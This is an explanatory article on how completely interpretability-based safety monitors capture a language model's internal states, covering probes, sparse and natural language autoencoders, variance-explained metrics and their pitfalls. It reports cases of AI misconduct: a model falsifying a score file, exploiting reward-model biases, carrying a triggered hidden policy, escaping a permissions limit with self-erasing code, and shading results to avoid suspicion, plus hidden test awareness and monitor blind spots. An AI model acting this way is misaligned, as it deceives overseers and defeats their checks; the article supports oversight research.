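# Measuring how completely safety monitors account for a model's internal states

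## What a monitor reads and what it can leave out

A safety monitor reads a language model's text or internal activations as the model runs and reports on what the model is representing or doing. Developers want these monitors because a model's written output may not reveal deception, sabotage, or good conduct that depends on the model recognising a test. Activations provide more information than the text alone, but no current monitor accounts for everything in them. A monitor's completeness is the share of a stated target that it accounts for.

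### Activations and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a vector, a list of numbers that runs to several thousand entries in a large model, and it passes this vector through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is an activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer ℓ as

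h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

The attention part brings in information from other token positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part works on the vector at a single position and often retrieves stored facts.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that at the first layer, the residual stream encodes little more than which token is at a given position. At the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to score every token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine the next token. The layers in between do the model's intermediate work, much of which never appears in the text. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example with the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the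 answer, but researchers found a pattern for it in the middle layers. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

The same thing happens in cases that matter for safety. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, placed Claude Opus 4.6 in a staged scenario where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The model declined. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but text decoded from its activations described a "constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". On ten of 16 evaluations, the decoded text showed awareness of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the written output showed none. Nobody can observe the model's true belief, so the researchers checked the measure indirectly. It fell or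 stayed the same when they made the test prompts more realistic, and on ordinary coding traffic it flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. This is decent evidence that the measure tracks something real, but it does not make the percentages a calibrated estimate of how often the model believes it is being tested.

### Five ways of turning an activation into a report

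A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads one property from an activation. Its builder collects activations from inputs with and without the property and fits weights that separate them. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers studied a model with a hidden harmful policy that a trigger in the prompt switched on. The researchers averaged the model's activations on a handful of prompts where the assistant answers "yes" to a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", subtracted the average for "no", and used the resulting direction as a detector. It separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99, meaning that a random triggered input scored higher than a random untriggered one more than 99 times in 100. Such high accuracy shows that the property can be decoded from the activation, but not whether the model uses it.

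A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to reconstruct an activation rather than to detect a single property. Its encoder converts the activation into a very long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder multiplies each non-zero entry by a learned direction and adds up the results. Training pushes this sum towards the original activation while keeping few entries non-zero; designs that fix the number of non-zero entries commonly allow between 32 and 150. Training does not label the directions. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes, a person or another model has to look at the inputs where a direction is most active and label it by what they share, and a label that fits those inputs may not fit new data.

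A natural language autoencoder (NLA) represents an activation in ordinary English instead of the SAE's list of entries. One language model, the verbaliser, takes in an activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. A second, the reconstructor, produces a vector from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser when this vector is close to the original activation. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained on three Claude models reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect reconstruction. The training does not require the descriptions to be true, and some contain false statements.

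An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert one or more activations into a prompt at placeholder tokens and follow them with a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". They trained their oracles on about a million examples, then tested them on 20 models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. One objection to such tools, which *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls text inversion, is that they may in effect reconstruct the text the model was processing and answer from that. Testing with a secret word that never appears in the text partly guards against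 this.

The Jacobian lens (J-lens) produces a ranked list of words. For each layer, its inventors measured how a small change in the activation alters the final layer at the same and later positions, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts. The average is a matrix, J. To read an activation, one multiplies it by J and applies the model's own unembedding, which gives every vocabulary token a score:

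lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix, and the softmax turns raw scores into proportions. Averaging removes what is specific to one prompt and leaves the model's general tendency to produce a word, now or later. The lens works on single tokens, so a concept like "photoperiodism" may show up only as "photo". In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens's readings are mostly noise.

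For measurement, the important difference among these tools is whether they rebuild the activation. SAEs and NLAs do, so comparing the rebuilt vector with the original gives them a natural score. Probes and activation oracles only answer questions, so they can be graded only on questions whose answers are already known. The J-lens's ranked list doesn't rebuild the activation, but *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also fits a non-negative combination of a few J-lens directions, usually no more than 25, to the activation. The result, the J-space component, can be compared with the original in the same way as an SAE's output.

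*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) groups NLAs and activation oracles together as "activation verbalisers". This is reasonable, since both produce English, but only the NLA has a reconstruction score. An oracle also answers only the questions an auditor thinks to ask, while an NLA can reveal things the auditor didn't anticipate. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, NLA descriptions showed that it represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it switched languages.

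### Four targets of completeness

Barez and colleagues define completeness as how much of a model's behaviour the identified components explain. They offer loss recovery, behavioural coverage and unexplained variance as ways to measure it, though unexplained variance concerns the activation directly and the behaviour only indirectly. A monitor can do well on one measure and badly on another, so a completeness figure means little without a stated target. There are four targets worth distinguishing.

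- **The activation's variance.** Activations differ from input to input, and a reconstruction captures some share of that difference.
- **The model's behaviour.** If the model runs on the monitor's reconstruction in place of the real activation, its predictions may or may not survive. The usual measure is loss recovered.
- **Facts known to be represented.** A researcher picks something the activation very probably holds and checks whether the monitor reports it. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses English essays by writers with nine different native languages. A writer's native language helps in predicting the next word, but an assistant is unlikely to volunteer it.
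- **Dangerous cases.** These are episodes of deception, sabotage or concealed goals, and the measure is how many of them the monitor flags.

Each figure also depends on the inputs, so a variance score computed on web pages is weak evidence about conversations in which a model is hiding something.

Suppose a model is editing a results file to make its own work look better. In this example, with invented numbers, the variance of its activations divides into uncorrelated parts: 60% reflects the topic, 30% the grammar, 1% the intent to mislead, and 9% everything else. A monitor that perfectly captures only topic and grammar explains 90% of the variance. If its reconstructions replaced the model's activations, the model would probably still write fluent sentences about results files, so the monitor might also pass a test of behaviour on ordinary text. But it would miss every falsification, and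 a monitor that also captured the intent would explain only one percentage point more of the variance.

A similar case occurred during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, when the model edited a score file directly instead of improving the system it was supposed to improve. Anthropic reports that the word "manipulation" appeared in the J-lens as the model typed the false values. The J-space component accounts for at most 10% of activation variance. When researchers deleted its most active contents throughout the text, the model still wrote fluently and extracted facts from passages about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning performance dropped to near zero. The J-lens is therefore roughly the opposite of the imaginary monitor, since it has a very poor variance score but gives useful readings in at least some dangerous cases. A few striking episodes cannot show how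 many such cases it would catch.

### Storage gaps and readout gaps

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) calls a monitor's failure to report information a readout gap if the activation contains that information and a storage gap if it does not.

To tell them apart, Dingeto generated synthetic texts by filling the slots of a fixed template, so that the true content was known exactly. Some slots came after the position where the NLA took its activation, which created a pure storage gap. No monitor could report their values from that position, and the NLA's statements about them were no better than chance. In a marketplace scenario, a newly fitted linear probe could decode other slots 55–72% of the time, but the NLA stated them correctly only 15–26% of the time. Because a simple probe could decode these slots, the shortfall lay with the NLA.

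The two gaps need different fixes. Fixing a storage gap requires reading another layer or position, because a better monitor at the same spot won't help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found what looks like a storage gap in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 deliberately trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. An NLA that read a layer just before the model's midpoint produced descriptions that mentioned reward-model bias, while descriptions from an NLA that read a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but not the general idea.

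An SAE at the earlier layer had entries for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. The NLA's output for the same layer did include that idea, which suggests a readout gap in the SAE. However, the NLA began as a copy of the model under study, so its weights already encoded some knowledge of those biases, and the idea could have come from those weights instead of from the layer.

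A storage gap is hard to prove outside a synthetic setting. When a linear probe finds nothing, the information may be absent, or the model may store it in a form no linear probe can read. A more flexible probe may compute the property from other cues even if the model doesn't store it. Calling something a storage gap therefore usually means only that every reader tried so far has failed to find the information.

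### The limit of a fixed list of concepts

Any monitor made of probes for a list of concepts chosen in advance has one kind of readout gap that follows from geometry alone. The clearest example is a set of emotion probes for Claude.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", with twelve stories per emotion on each of 100 topics. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed the directions that dominate emotionally neutral text. This gave one direction in activation space per emotion. A probe reading is the projection of an activation onto one of these directions. The directions carry information. For example, the "blissful" reading correlated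 at 0.71 with how strongly the model preferred an activity, and adding that direction to the activations raised the preference.

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, accepts that the probes pick up a signal but objects to what they must leave out. The probes cannot detect any dimension of the model's representations that is orthogonal (at right angles) to all 171 directions, because each reading is a projection onto one direction, and the projection does not change when the activation moves at right angles to that direction. The 171 directions can span at most 171 dimensions of a space that has thousands.

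Whether anything dangerous lies in that invisible region is an empirical question, and Peiris proposes a way to test it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's evaluations, describes two episodes of concealment. In one, the model got around a permissions limit with code that erased itself. In the other, it widened a confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious. Anthropic reported SAE features for both episodes, with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", but no emotion-probe readings. Peiris suggests running the probes on the same episodes. If the readings were flat while the SAE features were strongly active, the concealment would lie outside the emotion directions.

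Only one related measurement has been published, and it is suggestive rather than conclusive. For a different SAE feature, "unsafe and risky code", the ten closest emotion directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.13. Squaring that figure shows that a single emotion direction captures less than 2% of the feature, although all 171 together could capture much more. Adding a probe for concealment would help with concealment, but only if someone thinks to add it.

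## Computing the share of activation variance explained

Because SAEs and NLAs reconstruct the activation, an evaluator can score them without a list of concepts. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), and its complement is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU).

### Collecting the activations

The calculation starts with a choice of layer, token positions and text, all of which affect the result.

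The monitor usually determines which layer to measure, since developers train most SAEs and NLAs for a single layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose a layer two-thirds of the way through the model for the three Claude NLAs whose progress they tracked. A score at one layer is not evidence about other layers.

Activations early in a text are easier for an SAE to reconstruct, so Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, dropped the first 200 positions of every passage. They ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through each model and kept about 247,000 activations. Including the early positions would probably have raised the scores without any change in the SAEs.

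The choice of text can matter even more. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) compared SAEs trained on about 195,000 medical questions and answers with Gemma Scope, a public collection of general-purpose SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The medical SAEs explained roughly 15–20% more variance at every sparsity level. The Claude NLAs, by contrast, were trained on about 95% ordinary documents and 5% transcripts from earlier Claude models. Anyone who wants to monitor coding agents should therefore compute a new score on coding transcripts.

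After making these choices, the evaluator runs the model on the text and saves the activation h at each chosen position. The monitor then computes a reconstruction ĥ of each h. The text should not be in the monitor's training data, because an autoencoder may reconstruct activations from that data more accurately than those it processes in use.

### The formula and its variants

For N activations with mean h̄, the standard definition is

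FVE = 1 − [ Σ ‖h_n − ĥ_n‖² ] / [ Σ ‖h_n − h̄‖² ]

FVU = 1 − FVE

where ‖·‖² is the squared length of a vector and both sums run over all N activations. Perfect reconstruction gives an FVE of 1. A monitor that ignores its input and always outputs the mean gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative score.

Forgetting to subtract the mean in the denominator is an easy mistake, and it inflates the score. Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, made this mistake when scoring a simple method that replaces each activation with the centre of its cluster. Correcting the calculation lowered the score from 80% to 72% at one layer of a small model.

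A less obvious problem is when to divide. The formula above pools the errors, adding them all up and dividing once. Another version divides separately for each activation and then averages the ratios:

FVU (per sample) = (1/N) Σ ( ‖h_n − ĥ_n‖² / ‖h_n − h̄‖² )

Pooling the squared errors and averaging the per-sample ratios can give very different values for the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Suppose two activations have squared distances from the mean of 100 and 1, and the monitor's squared errors on them are 10 and 0.9. Pooling gives an FVU of 10.9/101, or about 11%, while averaging the ratios 0.1 and 0.9 gives 50%. The per-sample average isn't really a fraction of the variance. It gives extra weight to activations near the mean, and a single activation that lies almost exactly on the mean can badly distort it.

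Heimersheim reported that SAELens, a software library for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and SAEBench, a benchmark for them, both used the per-sample version of variance explained. Comparing their figures with pooled ones gave meaningless results. Across a set of SAEs, the two versions were roughly proportional, but the ratio between them differed by layer. Either version will therefore rank SAEs at a single layer in much the same order, as long as every SAE is scored with the same version.

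Published work uses two other variants. Engels and colleagues compute the explained share separately for each coordinate of the activation and average the results, which gives low-variance coordinates the same weight as high-variance ones. O'Neill and colleagues use 1 − Var(h − ĥ)/Var(h), where Var is the sum of the variances of all coordinates. Because variance ignores constant offsets, a constant error in the reconstruction lowers the pooled score but not this one. The pooled version with the mean subtracted is the best default, and anyone who uses another should say so.

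### A worked example

Suppose the activations vary along three independent directions, with variances of 98, 1.5 and 0.5. A monitor's reconstruction captures all of the variance along the first direction, half along the second and none along the third.

| Direction | Variance | Squared error left |
|---|---|---|
| First | 98 | 0 |
| Second | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 100 | 1.25 |

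The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 1.25/100, or 98.75%. A monitor that rebuilt only the first direction would still score 98%.

Suppose a second monitor rebuilds the first and third directions perfectly but misses the second. Its error is 1.5, so its FVE is 98.5%, slightly lower than the first monitor's. If the third direction carried the model's intent to deceive, the first monitor would be useless for detecting that intent but would still have the higher FVE.

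The dominant first direction can inflate the score because it is easy to reconstruct, so evaluators also compute the score with that direction removed. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many SAEs can reconstruct a single direction without error, including pairs with almost unrelated dictionaries.

### Training an NLA to raise its score

FVE is both a test of NLAs and part of their training, which directly minimises the squared error in FVE's numerator. Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the model under study, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer it has to rebuild. Without preparation, the verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received a mid-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with supervised training. They cut text snippets off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to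 list what a language model would be attending to at each cut. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This warm-up usually brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

Reinforcement learning did the rest. With z for a description and AR(z) for the vector rebuilt from it, each step makes two updates on a batch of activations:

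- The reconstructor takes a step of ordinary regression, which moves AR(z) closer to h.
- The verbaliser receives a reward based on −‖h − AR(z)‖².

Both updates use the same batch, but neither changes the other model. The reconstructor's gradient stops at the text, and the verbaliser's reward is computed with the reconstructor held fixed for that step. The two models adapt to each other only over many steps. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model helps keep the descriptions readable. In some early runs without the warm-up, the text became gibberish even as the FVE rose.

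The FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps added about the same amount, until it reached its final value of 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. A higher FVE doesn't guarantee a more useful NLA. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for two smaller Claude models, but did best on four of five tests of its descriptions' content.

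The fraction of variance explained (FVE) depends on both the verbaliser and the reconstructor, not only on the text. If a description mentions only "Korean dynastic history", the reconstructor can fill in whatever usually accompanies that topic in the activations. An FVE of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that a person reading the description learns 70% of what the activation contains. The verbaliser also samples its text at random, so the FVE is an average over many possible descriptions, and any particular one may score higher or lower.

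### Why activations get unit length

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scaled every activation to a length of one before computing errors, to keep training stable. Some models, including Gemma 3 27B, occasionally produce activations far longer than the rest. If one activation is 30 times as long as another and the monitor makes the same relative error on both, the longer one contributes 900 times as much squared error, so a few tokens with very long activations could dominate training. The researchers had first addressed this by taking a logarithm in the verbaliser's reward, and they kept it after they began scaling activations. Informal tests suggest that removing the logarithm slows training but gives better-written descriptions at the same FVE.

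Scaling every activation to unit length also means that the FVE no longer measures whether the monitor can recover the activation's original length. The denominator, which is the average squared distance from the mean, becomes 1 − ‖h̄‖². If all activations point in broadly similar directions, the mean might have a length of 0.8. The denominator is then 0.36, and an average squared error of 0.1 gives an FVE of 0.72. If the mean were zero, the same error would give an FVE of 0.9.

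Multiplying all activations by a single constant, unlike scaling each one to unit length, does not change the share of variance explained, because the constant cancels out. O'Neill and colleagues rescaled their activations by a constant before training. An NLA's score on unit-length activations and an SAE's score on activations of their natural length are therefore different measurements, even if both are 0.7.

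### Splitting the remainder

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a report on Claude 3 Sonnet in which sparse autoencoders of three sizes each explained at least 65% of the activation variance. Researchers call the unexplained remainder, here up to 35%, "dark matter", and Engels and colleagues tried to find out what it consists of.

They began with the SAE's error on each activation, e(h) = h − SAE(h). Using 150,000 activations, they fitted the matrix B that best predicts this error from the activation itself. They then tested it on the other 97,000 and split the error in two:

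LinearError(h) = B h

NonlinearError(h) = e(h) − B h

FVU_nonlinear = 1 − R²(h, SAE(h) + B h)

R² is again the share of variance explained, so FVU_nonlinear is the share that remains unexplained after adding the best linear prediction of the error to the SAE's reconstruction.

If an SAE has never learned a certain direction, its error always includes the activation's component along that direction. Extracting that component is a linear operation, so B can predict this part of the error exactly. Because B could not predict random noise unrelated to the activation, a predictable error is a sign that the SAE systematically leaves out certain directions.

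B predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE, and it predicted less for SAEs with larger dictionaries or more active entries. The SAEs' reconstructions were about 10% too short, but this doesn't fully explain why B could predict the error. If B were only correcting their length, the predicted error would point in nearly the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. The actual similarity was about 0.5.

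Larger dictionaries helped only with the linear part. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the survey gives the fitted curve for total FVU as

FVU ≈ 0.186 + 2.708 × width^(−0.317)

where width is the number of directions in the dictionary. By this formula, about 31% of the variance is unexplained at a width of 16,384 and 22% at about a million. The curve levels off at 18.6%, though that floor is an extrapolation beyond the widths anyone measured. Meanwhile FVU_nonlinear stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of both Gemma models, provided the number of active entries stayed the same. In other layers it appeared to fall a little with width, but there were too few SAEs to be sure. Allowing more active entries did reduce it.

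Engels and colleagues suggest three sources for the error:

- features that the dictionary hasn't learned yet
- a dense component of the activation that no small set of directions can express
- mistakes that the SAE itself introduces

They think the linear part mostly reflects the first two and the nonlinear part the third. Some of their evidence supports this. When they trained new SAEs on each part separately, the SAE for the nonlinear part left more variance unexplained (59%, against 54% for the linear part), and its entries were harder to interpret. They also built artificial activations from an SAE's own directions and added known amounts of noise to imitate the dense component and the SAE's mistakes. Their estimates correlated with the two kinds of noise at 0.98 and 0.90. However, the method failed when they built the artificial activations from random directions. Their account of what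 each part contains is therefore still a hypothesis, although the split itself is a sound measurement.

The researchers replaced the SAE's encoder with a slower algorithm that searches for a better combination of directions. Total FVU fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear part barely changed. If the SAE is responsible for the nonlinear error, the problem is probably the directions it learned rather than how it chooses among them. Outputs from SAEs on earlier parts of the model predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear error, so some of it can be traced to a source.

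A large SAE tends to reconstruct badly the same tokens that a small SAE does, so training a larger one is not a good way to fix a monitor's weak spots.

### Whether a better score means more features

The medical SAEs support the idea that the linear part of the error contains features an SAE could learn. O'Neill and colleagues applied the same decomposition to these SAEs and found that their error was smaller than that of general-purpose SAEs and harder to predict linearly. Focusing on one subject apparently let the dictionary capture structure that the general SAEs missed.

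A dictionary can explain more variance without finding new features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model sparse autoencoder (SAE) training as dividing a fixed number of directions among features. A feature that is either present or absent needs one direction. A curved feature, such as one whose values lie around a circle, can use many more, because adding directions lets each one cover a smaller arc, which slightly reduces the error. If the curved feature is common enough, refining it reduces the total error more than learning a rare feature would. In one simulation with a single curved feature, an SAE with 100 million directions found only 3 million features.

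Nobody knows whether real SAEs behave this way. Michaud and colleagues found that artificial curved features soon stopped taking up more directions if their strength also varied, and real curved features may well vary in strength too. The possibility is still a concern for safety monitoring because concealed goals are likely to be among the rare features.

An SAE can explain most of the variance in activations while recovering few of the features that produced them. The survey describes a test in which researchers generated activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and trained SAEs with 3,200 entries on those activations. Two SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only three of the true directions. When some features were much more common than others, the explained variance rose to 71% and the share of true directions matched rose to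 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common features. Random directions are a hard test because they lack the correlations and hierarchies that real features presumably have.

Even a perfect reconstruction can give the wrong list of features. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an example in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, with three features of strength 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 in a two-dimensional activation. The second and third point in opposite directions and mostly cancel, which leaves the activation (0.5, 0.2). An SAE that is optimal for reconstruction reports strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. These rebuild the activation exactly, but they understate the strongest feature and omit the third. The missing information isn't in the activation itself, because two strong features that cancel leave the same activation as one weak feature. Cui and colleagues prove that the problem disappears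 when features are so rare that they almost never occur together.

### What an overseer can conclude from the score

FVE works best for comparing versions of the same monitor on the same layer and text, using the same formula. Comparisons across studies are riskier, partly because researchers also use "dark matter" for quantities other than FVU. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* lists two, neither of which can be converted into a share of variance. One is the share of influence on a model's output that passes through the parts a tool failed to explain, which was 39% in one study. The other is the share of prompts for which researchers found a tool's explanation satisfying, which was about a quarter in another study.

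The squared error along any single direction can't exceed the total squared error, so a monitor must have reconstructed at least part of any direction that holds a larger share of the variance than the FVU. An FVE of 0.7 guarantees this only for directions that hold more than 30% of the variance, which is far more than one would expect of a specific intention or belief. The FVE would have to exceed 0.999 to guarantee the same for a direction that holds 0.1% of the variance.

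A low score is equally hard to interpret, because a component with little variance can have a large effect on behaviour, as the J-space component seems to.

FVE is also insensitive to failures on rare tokens, because it averages over all tokens. Suppose a model conceals something on one token in 10,000, and its activations there vary about as much as elsewhere. If the monitor does no better than the mean on those tokens, the overall FVE drops by at most about 0.01 percentage points. An overseer who has transcripts of such episodes should compute FVE on them separately.

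## Normalising the score and checking it against controls

A fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.9 can be a good result on one model and a poor one on another, because part of the variance may be trivial to rebuild and part may be impossible to predict from the monitor's input. Evaluators can correct for both. They can also run the same tool on an untrained network to see whether the score drops.

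### When one direction holds most of the variance

Many transformers produce massive activations, extremely large values in a few coordinates of the residual stream at a few token positions, often the first. Early MLP layers produce these values, which change little with the input. They turn certain tokens into attention sinks, which draw attention from later positions regardless of the text's content. Because massive activations lie very far from the mean, and in much the same direction, they dominate any sum of squared distances.

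Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan measured the effect in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. In the middle layers of the models they studied, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along the first principal component (PC1), the direction in which the activations vary most. Training creates this imbalance. In the small model Pythia-160M, PC1 held 5% of the variance in the token embeddings and 93% by the fourth layer. In untrained copies of the model, PC1 held about 4–5% throughout.

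PC1 contains little information that an overseer would want. In Qwen-2.5-7B, probes for properties such as sentiment and news topic averaged 86% accuracy both on the whole activation and with PC1 removed, but 39% on PC1 alone. The model still depends on PC1 to predict text. When the researchers fixed PC1 at its average value, Qwen's prediction loss (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) rose from 2.6 to 8.4.

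Content variance is the variance that remains after removing PC1. The squared error along PC1 and the squared error at right angles to it add up to the total, so the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) splits exactly:

FVU_total = w1 · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w1) · FVU_content

Here w1 is PC1's share of the variance, and the other two terms are the unexplained shares of the variance along PC1 and of the content variance. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained rebuilt PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term nearly vanishes, which leaves

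FVU_content ≈ FVU_total / (1 − w1)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, w1 was 0.99888 and FVU_total was 0.00037, so the SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance. Dividing FVU_total by 1 − w1, which is 0.00112, gives 0.33. The SAE therefore left a third of the content variance unexplained, about 890 times the unexplained share of the total variance. Using the content score instead of the total score can reverse a comparison between models. Of the nine models with full results, Qwen-2.5-7B had the best total score and the worst content score.

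The same correction changes the scores in the earlier example, where the variances were 98, 1.5 and 0.5 and the first monitor scored 98.75%. Excluding the first direction leaves a squared error of 1.25 out of a variance of 2, so FVU_content is 62.5% and the monitor's FVE falls to 37.5%. A monitor that rebuilt only the first direction falls from 98% to zero. The second monitor, which missed the second direction but rebuilt the third, falls from 98.5% to 25%. The second monitor still ranks below the first even if the third direction represents the intent to deceive, because content FVE also weights directions by their variance.

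The total score can also change for reasons unrelated to the monitor. Delisle and Tan tested one published SAE for Pythia-160M on passages of different lengths. Its total FVU rose from 2.4% on 128-token passages to 11.9% on 2,049-token passages, while its content FVU fell from 19.4% to 17.8%. Longer passages contain proportionally fewer first tokens, so massive activations lowered the total FVU less.

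Leaving out the first position solves the problem only in some models. It cut the first principal component's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 99.9% to 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, where massive activations also occur at other positions.

Rescaling each activation helps too. OpenAI's published GPT-2 SAEs centre and rescale every activation before encoding it, and on these rescaled activations their content FVU was about 3% larger than their total FVU. On the raw activations, one of these SAEs had a content FVU 10.9 times its total FVU. The NLAs described earlier work on activations of unit length, so massive activations probably distort their scores less, but confirming that would require a content score.

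### Removing the direction before training

Massive activations also affect which features an SAE learns. Researchers often rank features by importance, measured by how much the model's prediction loss rises when a single feature is set to zero. One would expect the highest-ranked features to be the most dependable in the dictionary.

Delisle and Tan found the opposite when they trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. They counted a feature as shared if the other SAE had a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. In five models, only 5–11% of the 50 most important features were shared, compared with 47–63% of all features.

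An SAE can rebuild PC1 exactly from a single feature that points along it, or from two features that each lie 80° from it on opposite sides, so that their sideways parts cancel. If PC1's strength is 1, deleting both features of the pair causes a squared error of 1. Deleting just one causes an error of about 8.3, because the other's sideways part is no longer cancelled. Each feature therefore looks extremely important, although another training run would probably produce a different pair.

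In the real SAEs, between 38 and 106 features per model together reconstructed PC1. These features made up about 1% of the dictionary, and fewer than 3% of them recurred in another run. Deleting only the sideways parts of the 50 most important features reproduced 88–100% of the damage in four models, which supports this explanation. An auditor who starts with the most important features could therefore spend much of the audit labelling artifacts of one training run.

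The researchers' fix, which they call bypass, takes three steps:

1. Subtract the mean from the training activations and find PC1.
2. Remove each activation's component along PC1 and train the SAE on the rest.
3. When using the SAE, add the removed component back to its reconstruction.

| Model | Variance along PC1 | Total FVU | Content FVU | Content FVU with bypass | Top 50 shared | Top 50 shared with bypass |
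|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 21.8% | 6% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 13.7% | 5.5% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 24.3% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 22.3% | 6% | 92% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 27.8% | 4% | 95.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.03% | 14.9% | 14.7% | 13% | 83% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.04% | 11.3% | 11.2% | 47.5% | 81% |
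| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 20.6% | 87% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 21.5% | 92% | 94.5% |

Bypass made the important features much more reproducible wherever PC1 had disrupted them. Its effect on reconstruction was large only in Qwen-2.5-7B, where content error fell by a third; elsewhere it fell by 0.8–4.9%. The SAEs had 64 active entries per token. On Qwen's ordinary tokens, the standard SAE used about 27 of them for features aligned with PC1, compared with about three in GPT-2 and one in Pythia-1.4B. Bypass frees those entries, so Qwen had the most room for improvement.

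Bypass also stores one extra number per token, the PC1 component. When the researchers removed one SAE entry to compensate, three of the four models they tested lost between a fifth and a third of the improvement in content error, while Qwen lost almost none.

Other results were less favourable. Across the whole dictionary, the proportion of shared features rose in some models and fell in others, staying between 44% and 68%. Automated descriptions of the most important features became less accurate in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 held only 11% of the variance, 96% of the top 50 features were already shared, and bypass lowered this to 92%.

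Excluding features aligned with PC1 from the importance ranking raised the proportion of the top 50 features that were shared to 77.5–96%, without retraining the SAE. Its content FVU stays the same because its reconstructions don't change.

### Setting a floor and a ceiling

Some evaluators score reconstructions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Activations from unrelated texts often point in similar directions, so even a reconstruction of the wrong activation can have a high cosine. Dingeto corrects for this by pairing reconstructions with mismatched activations and using their average cosine as a floor:

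normalised similarity = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

Normalised similarity is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect reconstruction. If a monitor's average cosine is 0.9 and the chance floor is 0.6, its normalised similarity is 0.75. A publicly released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.84 on this scale. When the floor comes from unrelated passages, a description that captures only a passage's general topic can still score above 0. Mismatched activations from passages on the same topic would give a stricter floor.

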